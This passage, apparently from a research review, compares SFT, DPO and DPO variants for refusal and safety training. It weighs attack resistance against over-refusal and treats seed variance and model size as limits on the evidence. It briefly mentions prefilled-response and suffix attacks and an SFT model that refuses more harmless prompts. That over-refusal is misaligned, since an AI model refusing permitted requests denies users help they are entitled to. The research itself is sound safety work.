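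Li, Wu and Liu (2026) found in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* that SFT resisted attacks better than DPO at a fixed training size but refused more harmless prompts. Once they capped over-refusal, DPO generally did better.

### Nineteen variants of DPO

Researchers have proposed many changes to DPO's loss, and they often report improvements in their own experiments. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared plain DPO with 19 variants under the same conditions, using each method to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school-level mathematics problems in five separate runs. The models trained with plain DPO solved 49.8 per cent of the test problems on average. After correcting for the 19 comparisons, Li found that no variant was significantly better than plain DPO and that one, SimPO, was significantly worse, by 11.5 percentage points.

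The study was too small to show that the variants make no difference. The best variant, ORPO, beat DPO by 4.1 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. Given how much the runs varied, a variant would have needed a lead of roughly six points to reach significance. Li states that the design could detect differences of about one point, which is hard to reconcile with ORPO's result. ORPO combines preference training with SFT, and SFT alone also beat DPO at this model size, so direct training on good answers may have helped here, as it did in refusal training.

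The result applies only partly to token-weighted refusal training, because none of the 19 variants weights individual tokens and Li ran no safety tests. Token weighting may also help more in refusal training, since a few tokens can determine whether a response is a refusal, whereas a solution to a mathematics problem can go wrong at many steps. The study is therefore not direct evidence against W-DOOR or TIS-DPO.

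Its findings about variation are more relevant. The five DPO runs differed only in their random seed, yet their results had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If attack success rates vary by a similar amount, one run per method isn't enough to establish that the weights produce a gain of one or two points.

Rankings also changed with model size. Of the five main methods trained on fixed data, SimPO was the worst at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion, where it solved 85.8 per cent of the problems, compared with 83.9 for DPO and 76.4 for SFT. The W-DOOR results come from models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, both released in 2024. They are weak evidence about the much larger models now in use, many of which reason before they answer, so a different part of the response may determine whether they refuse.

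The choice of method mattered much less on tasks unlike the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, the main methods differed by 19.3 points on the kind of problem used in training, but by only about half a point on harder mathematics and general reasoning. Zhao and colleagues' results on Llama show a weaker version of this pattern. Their four methods differed by 17.6 points under prefilled responses, which the training data imitates, and by about 5 points under each suffix attack.
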